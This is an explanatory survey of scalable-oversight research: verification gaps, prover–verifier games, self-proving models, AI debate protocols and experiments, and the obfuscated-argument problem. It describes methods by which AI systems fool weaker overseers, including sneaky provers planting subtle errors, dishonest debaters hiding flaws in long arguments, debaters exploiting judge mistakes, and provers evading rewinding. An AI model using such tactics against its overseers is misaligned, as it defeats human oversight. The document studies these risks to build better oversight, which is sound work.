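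A language model can learn to check answers without learning to find them. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) describes experiments with Hamiltonian cycles, routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Checking a route only means following it link by link, but nobody knows a fast method for finding one in general. Language models trained to recognise these routes did so accurately, even though they couldn't produce them.

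A factual claim, such as that a treaty dates from 1648, can't be checked by calculation, and a model that doesn't know the date may be no better at recognising it. According to *The Future of Facts* (2026), an earlier study found no gap between generating and verifying when it tested Qwen-2 on factual questions. *The Future of Facts* argues that a gap exists for facts and that this test missed it. It also cites cases where models were better at generating than at verifying, though on a different kind of task.

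A good checker may become less reliable as the model it checks improves. Gupta and Joshi report that one model-based checker rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% of those from a strong one. A strong model's remaining mistakes are probably the ones that look most like correct work. The same checker wrongly rejected 49% of right answers to the hardest quarter of problems, compared with 0.6% for the easiest.

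Asking several models helps less than you might expect, because they tend to make the same mistakes. In one study, the verdicts of nine leading models were worth about as much as two independent votes. The Miller–Rabin test draws fresh random numbers to make its rounds independent, but nobody has an equivalent way to make models' mistakes independent.

### Prover–verifier games

If a judge can't follow a solution, another option is to train the model to write solutions that are easier to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues tried this at OpenAI with school mathematics problems.

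In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), OpenAI first trained a large model only to get the right answers. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions became long and eventually almost unintelligible. People who had 45 seconds to judge each solution made nearly twice as many errors as they had with solutions from before this training.

The researchers then set up a game between that kind of large model, the prover, and a small verifier that had used about a thousandth of the computing in its initial training. Each round had two phases:

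1. They trained the verifier to tell right solutions from wrong ones, using an equal mix of both from the original prover and from earlier rounds.
2. They trained the prover in two roles. In the helpful role, it had to write right solutions that the verifier would score highly. In the "sneaky" role, it had to write wrong solutions that the verifier would score highly.

The reward in the second phase depended on how a solution's score compared with the average for its group. A helpful solution that scored 0.4 above average earned 0.4 if its answer was right and lost 0.4 if it was wrong. For a sneaky solution, the signs were reversed. Any solution that scored below average got −1, whether its answer was right or wrong.

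The wrong solutions that had fooled the verifier then went into its training data for the next round. The prover had to find new ways to fool it, and this took more and more training as the rounds went on.

In an example from OpenAI, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so he is 45. In round 1, the sneaky prover's solution correctly gave Shawna's age as 9 but then gave 9 × 5 as 36. By round 3, its arithmetic was correct, but it made Shawna five times as old as Aliya instead of three times, which gave 75 for the father. A reader who checked only the arithmetic would miss this mistake.

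In the main human study, 75 people had up to 45 seconds to judge each solution. The researchers excluded four people whose results were no better than chance and collected 15,983 judgements. People became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions from round to round. By the end, they judged these solutions about as well as those from before the training, and the prover was solving many more problems.

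The model trained with the game still solved fewer problems than the model trained only for right answers. Kim and Lee (2026) give the accuracies as 60% and 80% in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*. OpenAI says the game kept half of the improvement, which implies the model started at about 40%. Kirchner and colleagues call the lost accuracy a "legibility tax".

People also got worse at spotting the sneaky prover's mistakes in later rounds, but the evidence for this is weaker. It comes from a pilot study in which ten people saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or tiredness could have affected the results.

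Results were similar for verifiers between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's size, measured in compute. When the verifier was a ten-thousandth of the prover's size, training became unstable and the solutions were poor. A verifier as large as the prover didn't become harder to fool, and the solutions were hard for people to read. The researchers couldn't rule out that better settings would have fixed both problems.

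The game borrows its goals from interactive proofs, where an honest prover should succeed and a dishonest one should fail. Kirchner and colleagues prove that a perfect outcome of the game would have both properties, but the proof assumes an idealised prover, and training is not guaranteed to reach that outcome. They also trained several new provers to attack each verifier. After the first round, verifiers a hundredth of the prover's size withstood every attack for as long as it ran. This result covers only the attacks that the researchers tried, unlike the bound for the sum-check protocol, which covers every possible prover.

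The method also needs the right answers in advance, because the rewards depend on them. The researchers wanted to help people supervise AI on problems people can't solve, which have no answer key. A model trained to write clearly on school problems might also write clearly on those, but the researchers used only one set of problems and didn't test this.

### Later work on readable solutions

Kirchner and colleagues suggested that one model could solve the problem and another could rewrite the solution for the reader. Kim and Lee tried this with smaller models. They trained a solver only to get the right answer, then trained a "translator" to rewrite its solutions so that a weaker verifier could check them, without changing the answers. On 1,024 test problems, the solver got 57.0% right, and 56.9% were right after translation. A single model trained with a method like Kirchner's got 22.3%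 right.

This suggests the legibility tax is avoidable, but Kim and Lee didn't test whether people found the solutions easier to check. Their single model also had to write its final solution without rough work first, which may explain part of its low score.

The translator has to keep the solver's answer even when it is wrong, so its rewrite could make a mistake look more convincing. To discourage this, the reward penalises the translator when its rewrite of a wrong solution scores well with the verifier.

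Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, studied 12 models without this kind of training. They gave parts of each model's working to much weaker models and measured how often the weaker models could then finish the problem. Across 84,396 pieces of working, more accurate models tended to be slightly less helpful, with a correlation of −0.39. GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate of the 12 but ranked eleventh for helpfulness.

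Clear exceptions included Kimi-K2-Thinking, which had the third-highest accuracy and the most helpful working of all. Helping a weak model finish a problem is also different from helping it find a mistake. The researchers found that success at the first predicted success at the second to some extent in mathematics and logic, but less so for questions that depended on facts.

### Models that prove their answers

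Self-proving models avoid the weakness of a trained verifier by using one written by people. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes the approach, which Noga Amit and colleagues introduced. The model gives an answer and then has to prove to a fixed verifier that the answer is correct. The verifier must reject wrong answers from any prover, however it was trained. Training affects only how often the model can prove its right answers.

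For example, a model asked for the greatest common divisor of 3233 and 793 could answer 61 and add the equation 3233 − 4 × 793 = 61. The verifier confirms that 61 divides both numbers and that the equation is true. Any number that divides both 3233 and 793 must also divide the left-hand side, and therefore 61, so no common divisor can be larger than 61. A wrong answer can't pass the check, so if the model makes a mistake, the user gets no verified answer.

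A trainer can safely reward a model for passing a check like this, because a wrong answer is never rewarded. But somebody first has to work out what would prove an answer correct and write a program to test it. Kirchner's verifier learned from examples and could judge ordinary written explanations, which is why it could be fooled. For most questions that people ask language models, such as whether an essay is fair or a business plan is sensible, nobody knows how to write a verifier that never accepts a wrong answer.

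## Debate between two AI systems before a weaker judge

A person can judge an essay or a business plan without a formal test, but may miss its flaws. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed training a second AI system to point them out. A debate goes like this:

1. Two AI systems, Alice and Bob, receive the same question and each gives an answer.
2. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
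3. A human judge decides which of them said the most useful true things.
4. The winner gets a reward and the loser an equal penalty, so training makes each of them better at winning.

Unlike the prover–verifier games described earlier, debate needs no answer key, because the reward depends only on the judge's decision. Nobody tells either system to lie, and both may give the same answer. After training, a user can take the answer without running the debate.

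Suppose two AI systems, Alice and Bob, debate where the judge should go on holiday. Alice says Alaska, and Bob says Bali. Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an express passport service takes only two weeks. If Alice has no answer to that, Bob wins, and the judge has heard the deciding facts without having to hear every argument about beaches and weather.

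Debate works only if lying is harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues call this their central claim and say that only experiments can show whether it holds for a given kind of question.

### From P to PSPACE

To see how much debaters could help a judge in principle, Irving and colleagues replaced the person with a polynomial-time algorithm and asked which yes-or-no questions it could settle:

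| Who helps the judge | What the judge checks | Class of questions |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | The question itself | P |
| One adviser | A certificate | NP |
| Two opponents, one move each | A claim and the best reply to it | Σ₂P, one level above NP |
| Two opponents, polynomially many moves | A whole debate | PSPACE |

A board game illustrates the last row most clearly. If White claims a forced win within a million moves on the thousand-by-thousand chessboard mentioned earlier, two perfect players can settle the claim by playing one game. White wins if a forced win exists, and otherwise Black avoids losing. The judge only has to know the rules and see whether White won.

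Sum-check also reaches PSPACE, using a single prover and random questions. Debate needs no random questions, but it assumes two players who have unlimited computing power and always make the best move. If Black played carelessly, White could win a game it couldn't have forced, and the judge would get the wrong answer. The judge must also apply the rules without error. Irving and colleagues offer the comparison with PSPACE as an analogy and don't expect real systems to reach all of it.

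### A dispute about a million steps

Debaters can also settle a dispute about a long calculation. Suppose the calculation starts with 1 and doubles it a million times, keeping only the remainder on division by 101. The result is 1, because every 100 doublings bring the remainder back to 1. Alice claims that the result is 7, and the judge doesn't know the shortcut.

1. Alice has to say what the remainder was after 500,000 doublings. Suppose she truthfully says 1. She is now making two shorter claims, that the first 500,000 doublings lead from 1 to 1 and that the other 500,000 lead from 1 to 7.
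2. Bob says which half is wrong. Here it is the second. If Alice had given a false halfway value, Bob could have picked the first.
3. Alice gives the remainder halfway through the disputed half, Bob picks again, and they carry on until one step is left.

Twenty rounds are enough, because 2²⁰ is 1,048,576. If Alice gives true halfway values throughout, she ends up claiming that doubling 51 gives 7. The judge doubles 51, gets 102, sees that the remainder is 1, not 7, and declares Bob the winner. If Alice had told the truth about the result, she could have won by giving true halfway values throughout, because the last step would have been right whichever halves Bob picked.

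Pietrzak's protocol for the Mersenne search also halves a calculation, but it doesn't need Bob because it relies on a special property of squaring. If Bob chooses the half to check, halving works for any calculation whose state at each step is short enough to write down. But Bob has to know which half is wrong, which normally means doing the whole calculation himself.

The debaters can settle a count in a similar way. Suppose Alice says there are 9,600 primes below 100,000, when there are 9,592. She has to say how many lie in each half of the range, and Bob picks a half with a wrong count. After 17 rounds they are arguing about a single number, and the judge tests whether it is prime.

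The method fails for calculations that involve chance. If Alice has to simulate a million coin flips, she can report heads every time. A million heads in a row would almost certainly never happen, but no single flip is wrong, so Bob has no step to point to.

### Debating about six pixels

Language models in 2018 were too weak to debate in ordinary language, so Irving and colleagues tried a simpler game with MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits. The judge was a small neural network that saw only six pixels of an image. One debater argued for the right digit and the other for a wrong one, and they took turns revealing pixels, three each.

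The judge named the right digit 59.4% of the time when the six pixels were random, while the honest debater won 88.9% of the time when the debaters chose them. With four pixels the figures were 48.2% and 85.2%. The researchers made the test hard for the honest debater by giving the liar the win if any of the nine wrong digits would have fooled the judge. But the liar had to name a digit in advance and stick to it. When any wrong guess by the judge counted as a win for the liar, the honest debater's win rate with six pixels fell to 74.4%.

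The debaters could choose which pixels to show but couldn't fake them. In an ordinary conversation either side can make up a fact, so the result is weak evidence about debates in words.

Irving and colleagues also gave reasons why debate might fail. Judges may side with whatever they already believe. A debater much stronger than its opponent may be able to tell lies that the opponent can't refute. Training may also cycle between honesty and lying, because two honest debaters could forget how to expose lies, and then lying would start to win debates again.

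### Doubly-efficient debate

Bob could manage a million doublings, but PSPACE includes calculations with exponentially many steps, which no real debater could carry out. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents debates in which the honest side can win with a feasible amount of work. For a task of T steps, the honest debater needs roughly T log T steps, even against a liar with unlimited computing power, and the judge does far less work.

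Brown-Cohen and colleagues also allow for human judgement. Part of a task may be to decide whether a scientific study has a clear flaw, and no program defines what counts as one. They treat such decisions as an oracle, a black box that takes a question and answers yes or no. The debaters use what they learned in training to predict what people would say. The judge has to ask real people, which is slow and expensive, so the aim is to ask as few questions as possible. Sum-check can't help, because it needs a formula for the whole calculation and nobody has a formula for human judgement. IP = PSPACE can be false when a calculation uses a black box.

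If people always give the same answer to the same question, the judge needs only a fixed number of human answers, however long the task. One debater, Alice, writes out every step. The other, Bob, names one that he says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. In this version the judge can also question separate copies of a debater that can't communicate with each other, which makes it harder for a dishonest debater to give consistent answers.

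A second theorem covers cases where people disagree. In an example from the paper, a researcher asks whether caffeine helps students learn, and Alice reviews the published studies. She leaves one out, saying that it has a clear flaw and that three quarters of people would agree. If Bob objects, the judge asks human raters whether the study has a clear flaw. Alice wins if the share who agree is close enough to three quarters.

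Alice and Bob also draw any random outcomes together, so Alice can't claim that a million coin flips all came up heads. Each supplies a random number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's, and the fractional part of the sum decides the outcome. The result is random as long as at least one of them is honest.

The number of human answers needed in this version grows with K², where K measures how sensitive the result is to small changes in people's opinions. If K is 2, shifting the chance of a "yes" by one percentage point on every question shifts the chance of a final "yes" by at most two points. Debate reduces the judge's work when K grows more slowly than √T, where T is the number of steps. For some tasks K is proportional to T, and then debate saves the judge no work.

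The fixed number can still be large. With K = 1, the protocol as printed requires the judge to collect about 20 million answers to the one disputed question, because the judge has to measure a probability to within a fraction of a percentage point. The constants were probably chosen to make the proof easy, and the version that Brown-Cohen and colleagues formalised in Lean uses different ones. The honest side is then guaranteed only a 60% chance of winning, though the judge can raise this by repeating the debate and taking the majority result.

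The theorems also cover answers that Alice comes up with herself, provided she can give an argument that people could check by reading it in full, however long that took. They assume that the debaters predict people's answers accurately. They don't cover a judge who is reliably wrong about some questions, or arguments too long for anyone to check, which raise the problem of obfuscated arguments discussed below.

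### How little the judge has to read

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) counts the bits a judge has to read from the question and the debate. Suppose a calculation uses a million logic gates, each of which combines two bits into one. Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob gives the number of a gate whose output doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads that 20-bit number, the gate's output and its two inputs, which is 23 bits in total, compared with the million bits Alice wrote.

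In general, the judge reads about log₂ s + 3 bits for a circuit of s gates. The same method reduces the judge's work in a longer debate. After the debate, Alice writes out every step the judge would take to decide, and Bob points to a step that is wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use this to show that PSPACE/poly is exactly the set of problems a judge can decide by reading a number of bits proportional to log n, where n is the length of the question. PSPACE/poly is PSPACE with some extra fixed information allowed for each length of question.

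The judge can't do much better. If the answer depends on every one of the question's n bits, the judge needs at least log₂ n readings, because each reading has only two possible results and 20 readings can lead to only about a million places. Letting the judge choose places at random saves at most three readings.

The upper bound on how many bits the judge must read depends on the size of the circuit that does the judge's work. For a question of a million bits, the bound is about 63 if the circuit has n³ gates, where n is the length of the question in bits. The paper's figure of around 20 for a question of that length, however complex the problem, is therefore too optimistic as a general rule, although 63 bits is still very little to read.

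The theorem assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power and that the judge follows a known set of rules. It also counts only the judge's reading, not the work of making sure that the circuit answers the right question. A person told to look at gate 614,207 can check that gate in seconds, but someone must still have done that other work. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open what happens when the debaters have limited computing power, and how many readings are needed when the judge also has to consult people about their values.

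### Replacing the second debater with a saved state

In all these debates, one side has to argue for the truth. If both systems defend the same false answer, nobody points out the mistake. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) avoids that assumption by using a single untrusted prover and a verifier that controls the computer the prover runs on. The verifier can therefore save the prover's state and restore it later, which erases the prover's memory of everything after the save.

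1. The prover carries out the task and records every step, including every answer it expects from the human-judgement oracle. It encodes the record so that changing one entry would change the encoded version in many places.
2. The verifier saves the prover's state.
3. The verifier asks for one small piece of the encoded record, restores the saved state, asks for another piece, and so on. The prover can't adapt an answer to the other questions, so it can do no better than if it had published a fixed record.
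4. From these pieces the verifier checks that the steps follow from one another. (This takes several rounds, with a new saved state for each.)
5. The verifier picks some of the recorded oracle answers at random and compares them with what the oracle really says.

The last step works only for robust tasks, where the result stays the same even if a certain share of the oracle's answers are wrong. Suppose that share is 30%. A prover that reports a false result must have recorded more than 30% of the answers wrongly. The chance that 80 random checks all miss the wrong answers is less than 0.7⁸⁰, or about one in two trillion.

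Many important tasks are not robust. Brown-Cohen and colleagues mention contracts in which a misplaced comma cost millions. If one wrong answer in a thousand can change the result, 80 random checks will probably miss it. A debate can still handle this case, provided Bob spots the wrong answer.

Guan and colleagues tested their protocol on MNIST, using a six-pixel classifier like the 2018 judge as the oracle. The task was to show the classifier many random sets of six pixels from one image and report whether it chose a given digit for most of them. As the number of sets rose from 256 to about 67 million, the median number of queries the verifier made to the classifier stayed between 74 and 80. For the largest task, the verifier took 1.9 milliseconds, while doing the task directly took 15.5. Doing the task directly was faster when there were fewer than about seven million sets.

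The prover took about 60 times as long as doing the task directly. This is far below the thousandfold overhead estimated earlier for proving a language model's output, but the task was also much simpler. The classifier's answers were stored in a table, so querying it took almost no time. With a slower oracle, such as a person, the verifier would save time on much smaller tasks and the prover's overhead would shrink.

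In a second test, the researchers took Flock, a recent system for proving that a computer ran a hash function correctly, and replaced its cryptography with rewinding. This made the prover 1.8 to 2.1 times as fast. Part of the gain came from lower security settings, which are enough here because a rewound prover gets only one try, in front of the verifier, instead of unlimited private tries.

Guan and colleagues acknowledge the limits of their MNIST test. They picked images for which the task was robust. The verifier could also have estimated the majority vote without a prover, by showing the classifier about 80 random sets of pixels. They didn't test a task where later questions depend on earlier answers, which is where the protocol would be useful. They also assumed that saving and restoring the prover takes no resources, which wouldn't be true for a large AI model. And the guarantee fails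 if the prover can leave itself notes somewhere that the verifier doesn't rewind.

### Experiments with human judges

The theorems assume perfect debaters and mostly reliable judges, so researchers have to test whether debate helps with real debaters and judges. These experiments usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one AI system argues for an answer without an opponent.

Early experiments often gave the debaters information that the judge lacked, as a stand-in for greater ability. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), the debaters could quote evidence from a text and the judge could respond between turns. Debate did better than consultancy in experiments where the text was hidden from the judge. But *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in a 2024 study, debate without hidden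 information was not consistently better than letting the judge answer alone. Some of the gains with a hidden text may therefore have come from the judge seeing quotations from it rather than from better checking.

Carro and colleagues tested debate without hidden information. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten scientific and technological topics that few people know well, such as supersonic aircraft. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each argued for one of the statements, in three turns of up to 100 words. Across five experiments, 507 people served as judges. Each person chose a statement, read one debate or took part in a consultancy, and chose again.

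Debate raised the share of right choices from 41.3% to 57.6%. In the consultancy group, the share fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance.

The improvement is real but easy to overrate. The judges had two options, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. The debate group started below that, partly because the researchers arranged for about half the judges to begin with a false belief about the topic. A debate that only made people doubt their first answer could have moved them most of the way to 50%. The reported percentages fit a group of 92 people, of whom 38 were right before the debate and 53 after. If all 92 had guessed after the debate, there would have been about a 9% chance of 53 or more being right. The consultancy group started ten percentage points higher, so it had less room to improve.

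When several people judged a debate and the researchers weighted their votes, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. But when similar judges discussed their answers in groups, correct minorities gave way more often than incorrect ones. When judges answered a new question on the same topic, accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but the increase was not statistically significant.

### Experiments with model judges

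Model judges benefited less consistently. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4% with debate, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, although that fall could be due to chance. Adding more model judges didn't help significantly. The models already knew most of the answers, so there were fewer mistakes for debate to correct.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reported more encouraging results for model judges. Its debates were about factual claims on COVID-19, and the judges were either people with strong views on the subject or models instructed to imitate such people. With debate, the people were right 70.1% of the time and the models 78.5%.

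*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) examines when debate helps a model judge. It uses programming problems and ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles, because a program can check the answers to both. A strong model proposed a solution, and a critic of the same strength said whether it was right and why. A weaker model then judged the solution. The table shows how much the critic improved the judge's score compared with consultancy. The score gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions.

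| Task | Proposer and critic | Judge | Change in score (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 |
| Puzzles | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | +15.7 |

The first gain shrank to 7.3 points with simpler instructions, and the two smallest changes could be due to chance. In the three successful pairings, the critic was clearly better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge. Those judges also checked solutions much less often once a critic had spoken, and tended to report the disagreement instead of investigating it. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairings are too few to establish a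 rule, but anyone planning to use debate could measure the critic's advantage and the judge's checking in advance.

Where debate helped, judges accepted wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected correct ones about as often as before. This is useful for training because a model can learn to exploit false acceptances.

Nearly all the gain came from the critic's first statement, and further rounds of argument made no measurable difference. In the complexity comparison, that is a debate of two moves, much shorter than the debates that reach PSPACE. A critic can often give an input on which a program fails, and the judge can check that directly, so there may have been little left to argue about. Longer debates could still be useful for questions where a criticism needs an answer, but these experiments don't show that.

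Most of these experiments also used models not trained to debate, although the 2018 proposal was a training method. Carro and colleagues describe two studies from 2026 that did train models to debate. In one, training on rewards from a weaker model judge made the debaters more accurate at mathematics but also taught them to exploit the judge's mistakes. In the other, models trained through debate exploited flaws in their reward less than models trained in the standard way on another model's ratings.

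## Arguments whose flaws are too hard to find

In the dispute over a million doublings, Bob won because he could always tell which half of Alice's calculation was wrong. Sometimes an honest debater can't do this. Bob may know that Alice's conclusion is false, and therefore that at least one of her steps is false, but have no feasible way to find out which. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano called this the obfuscated argument problem and said they had no fix for it.

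*Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) gives the example of a programmer who submits a change that puts all the logic for a task into one giant function. A reviewer can be fairly sure that it contains bugs without knowing where they are, and the programmer probably doesn't know either.

### Debates about physics problems

Barnes and Christiano's team had people debate physics problems, with one person defending the right answer and another a wrong one. The judges had passed a short test of critical reasoning but had got at least one easy physics question wrong. In each round the debaters supported their answers with smaller claims, and the next round was about one of those claims. Dishonest debaters found many tricks, such as using an ambiguous word and later choosing whichever meaning suited them. The team changed the rules to counter these tricks, but dishonest debaters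 could still succeed with obfuscated arguments, whose flaws were too hard to find.

A dishonest debater can build an argument with a hard-to-find flaw without knowing where the flaw will end up. Suppose Alice wants to defend a false claim F. She picks a statement A that has a 50% chance of being true, and claims both "A" and "if A, then F". If A is false, the first claim is false, and if A is true, the second is false, because F is false. So exactly one of the claims is false, but someone who doesn't know whether A is true can't tell which. With a slightly longer construction, Alice can split both claims again without adding a second falsehood. After ten rounds of splitting, she has 1,024 claims, each with a 99.9% chance of being true.

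A physicist might see from the conservation of energy that Alice's answer is wrong, but that wouldn't show which of the 1,024 claims is false.

The judge can't reject every long argument in which one error would be fatal, because honest arguments can look the same. Barnes and Christiano give two honest examples that had reached about 30 claims with less than half the argument written out. The two sides' probabilities for the final claims differed by at most about four percentage points (100% against 96%). The judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a claim to favour the honest side, which is probably too much to ask of a person.

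The team thought it could build arguments like this for every physics problem it had studied, but it had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws. In a 2025 comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Barnes wrote that her recipe might not work for every claim, and that the honest debaters might have done better with several independent lines of evidence. The debates therefore show that the problem can arise between people, but not how often it would arise between AI systems.

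### An argument that RSA-2048 is prime

Barnes and Christiano also give an example that uses factoring, slightly adapted here. Alice claims that RSA-2048 is prime. If it weren't, it would have a prime factor no larger than its square root, which has 309 digits. Alice picks a number X so that such a factor would be about equally likely to be above or below X. She then makes two claims, that there is no prime factor below X and that there is none between X and the square root.

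Bob can run a primality test in well under a second, and it shows that the number is composite, so he knows that one of Alice's claims is false. But if he could always tell which, he could factor the number by halving the range about 1,024 times. He can only say that one of the claims must be wrong. Alice can reply in the same way to Bob's proof that the test works, by saying that one of its steps must be wrong but she doesn't know which.

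The gap between finding and checking, which protects the owner of an RSA key from attackers, also prevents the judge in this debate from exposing Alice's lie. A single division by the right number would refute her, but nobody can feasibly find that number.

Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat debate. Bob's proof is short enough for the judge to check in full, and he could argue that a mistake in it would be much easier to find than a factor of RSA-2048. The physics arguments are harder to deal with because the honest side's argument is also long.

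### Following one branch

Suppose Alice splits her claim into ten claims, one of them false, and does the same to whichever claim the debate turns to next. If Bob has no idea where the flaw is, he can only pick a claim at random each time.

| Rounds of splitting | Claims at the end | Chance that a given one is true | Chance that one branch ends at the false one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 90% | 1 in 10 |
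| 2 | 100 | 99% | 1 in 100 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 99.9% | 1 in 1,000 |
| 6 | 1,000,000 | 99.9999% | 1 in 1,000,000 |

With q claims per split and d rounds, a debate has a 1 in q^d chance of reaching the false claim. With ten claims per split and three rounds, the judge would need about 3,000 debates for a 95% chance of reaching it at least once. For RSA-2048, splitting the range of possible factors until each claim covers a single number leaves roughly 10^308 claims.

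The judge learns very little from claims that pass. Suppose the judge thinks Alice is equally likely to be honest or lying, and checks 100 of the 1,000 final claims at random. All 100 will be true if she is honest, but there is also a 90% chance of this if she is lying. After 100 successful checks, the judge should put the probability that she is honest at only about 53%.

### Writing out the whole argument

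One reply is to allow only arguments that the debaters can write out in full, as in the doubly-efficient debate of Brown-Cohen and colleagues. Bob can then read the whole argument and find any false step, because Alice had time to write all of it. Alice can't defend the claim about RSA-2048 this way, because a person can't directly judge the statement "there is no factor below X", and she could never write out all the divisions needed to prove it.

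But honest debaters also have to write everything out. For a large change to a program, they would have to write documentation detailed enough to answer every plausible criticism in advance. The original hope for debate was that the judge could trust a huge argument after seeing only a small part of it.

Barnes and Christiano had already considered this option. They noted that if the debaters have time to write out every step, a model trained to imitate a human checker could read the whole argument without a debate. They concluded that debaters limited to polynomial time can establish only answers to problems in the class MA, which is roughly NP with a verifier that may use random numbers. MA is thought to be far smaller than PSPACE. They also argued that experts are often justifiably 90% sure of an answer that they couldn't prove to a layperson step by step in a reasonable time.

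### Prover–estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) instead changes Bob's task. Bob, the estimator, only has to give sensible probabilities rather than find the false claim, and Alice, the prover, has to show that his probabilities are wrong.

1. Alice says whether the original claim is true, and Bob gives the probability that it is.
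2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too low, too high or about right, and splits the claim into smaller ones.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the smaller claims, including the probability of each combination of true and false answers.
4. Alice picks one of the smaller claims, and they repeat steps 2 and 3 for it. After d rounds of splitting, Alice makes a last guess about Bob's probability, and a person judges the claim.

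In each round Alice receives

w × s × (v − p),

and Bob loses the same amount. Here p is Bob's probability for the current claim, and s is 1 if Alice called it too low, −1 if she called it too high and 0 if she called it about right. To get v, a computer draws a set of answers at random from Bob's new probabilities and works out whether they make the current claim true (1) or false (0). At the end, v is the person's verdict. The weight w is 1 for that verdict and is divided by a fixed number ρ for each earlier round. Alice also gets a small opening reward of 1/ρ^(d+1) if a random draw using Bob's first probability agrees with her answer.

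In an example with ρ = 4, one round of splitting produces 100 smaller claims, all of which must be true for the original claim to hold. Alice is lying, and neither side knows which of the 100 is false. Bob gives the original claim a probability of 0. He then says exactly one of the 100 is false and it could be any of them, so he gives each a 99% chance of being true. Alice gets no opening reward and, because Bob's two estimates are consistent, nothing in the first round. She picks one of the 100 and says 99% is too low. She has a 99% chance of gaining 0.01 and a 1% chance of losing 0.99, so on average she gains nothing, even though Bob never found the flaw.

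Suppose all 100 claims are true but Bob gives the same probabilities. Alice picks any claim, says that 99% is too low, and gains a certain 0.01. If Bob had agreed with her from the start, she would have received the opening reward of 1/16, or about 0.06. Bob therefore loses less by disputing a true claim than by accepting it, and the honest argument fails too.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues rule out this second case with a condition called stability. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each smaller claim has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion has a probability of at most ρ × ε of being wrong, however the errors are related. The argument with 100 claims has a ρ of 100, because a 1% chance of error in each claim could make the conclusion certain to be false.

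Their theorem has two parts:

- If Alice can answer all the smaller claims correctly and her argument is ρ-stable, she can secure an average payoff of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), even against a Bob with unlimited computing power.
- Whatever strategy Alice uses, some Bob can hold her average payoff to at most c/ρ^(d+1) + η, where c is the share of questions she answers correctly and η is a small margin. This holds even if her arguments are unstable.

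With ρ = 4 and three rounds, an Alice who is always right can earn at least 1/256, while one who is right half the time earns at most 1/512 plus η. If η is small enough, training for a higher payoff therefore favours true answers. (The first part allows exceptions on a small share of questions.)

Bob needs more computing for a smaller η. In the proof, his size is proportional to 2^(3q)/η², among other factors, where q is the number of smaller claims per split. For ten claims, 2^(3q) is about a billion, so describing the effort as "comparable" is accurate only when q is very small. The proof also builds Bob with a procedure that nobody could run, because each step needs the true answers. It therefore shows that a suitable Bob exists, but not that training would find one.

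The first version of the paper defined stability with conditional probabilities, which made the main theorem wrong. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the error, and joined the paper as authors. The correction also matters for *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), which outlines how a developer might argue that an AI system is safe. That sketch depends on having a protocol that avoids obfuscated arguments.

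### How demanding stability is

An argument from many separate pieces of evidence can be stable. Suppose a drug counts as effective if most of 99 published studies support it, and 66 do. Someone would have to overturn 17 of the 66 to change the result, so ρ is 66/17, or about 3.9. If only 50 studies support it, overturning one is enough, and ρ is 50. If the drug counted as effective only when all 99 studies supported it, and they all did, ρ would be 99.

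*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) uses this quantity in a simpler protocol. Alice splits her claim into smaller ones and says which are true. If her argument is too sensitive to errors, she loses at once. Otherwise Bob picks one of the smaller claims at random, giving more weight to those that matter more. If Alice is lying, in each round he has at least a 1/ρ chance of picking a claim she answered falsely, and he doesn't need to know which those are.

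| What the conclusion needs at each split | ρ | Guaranteed chance of catching a lie in three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| A majority of 99 studies, when Alice says 66 support it | 3.9 | 1 in 58 |
| A majority of 99 studies, when Alice says 50 support it | 50 | 1 in 125,000 |
| All 99 claims | 99 | 1 in 970,299 |

A judge could repeat the first kind of debate a few hundred times and be almost certain of catching a lie. In the last row, the judge's chance of catching a lie is no better than if they picked one of the 970,299 final claims at random.

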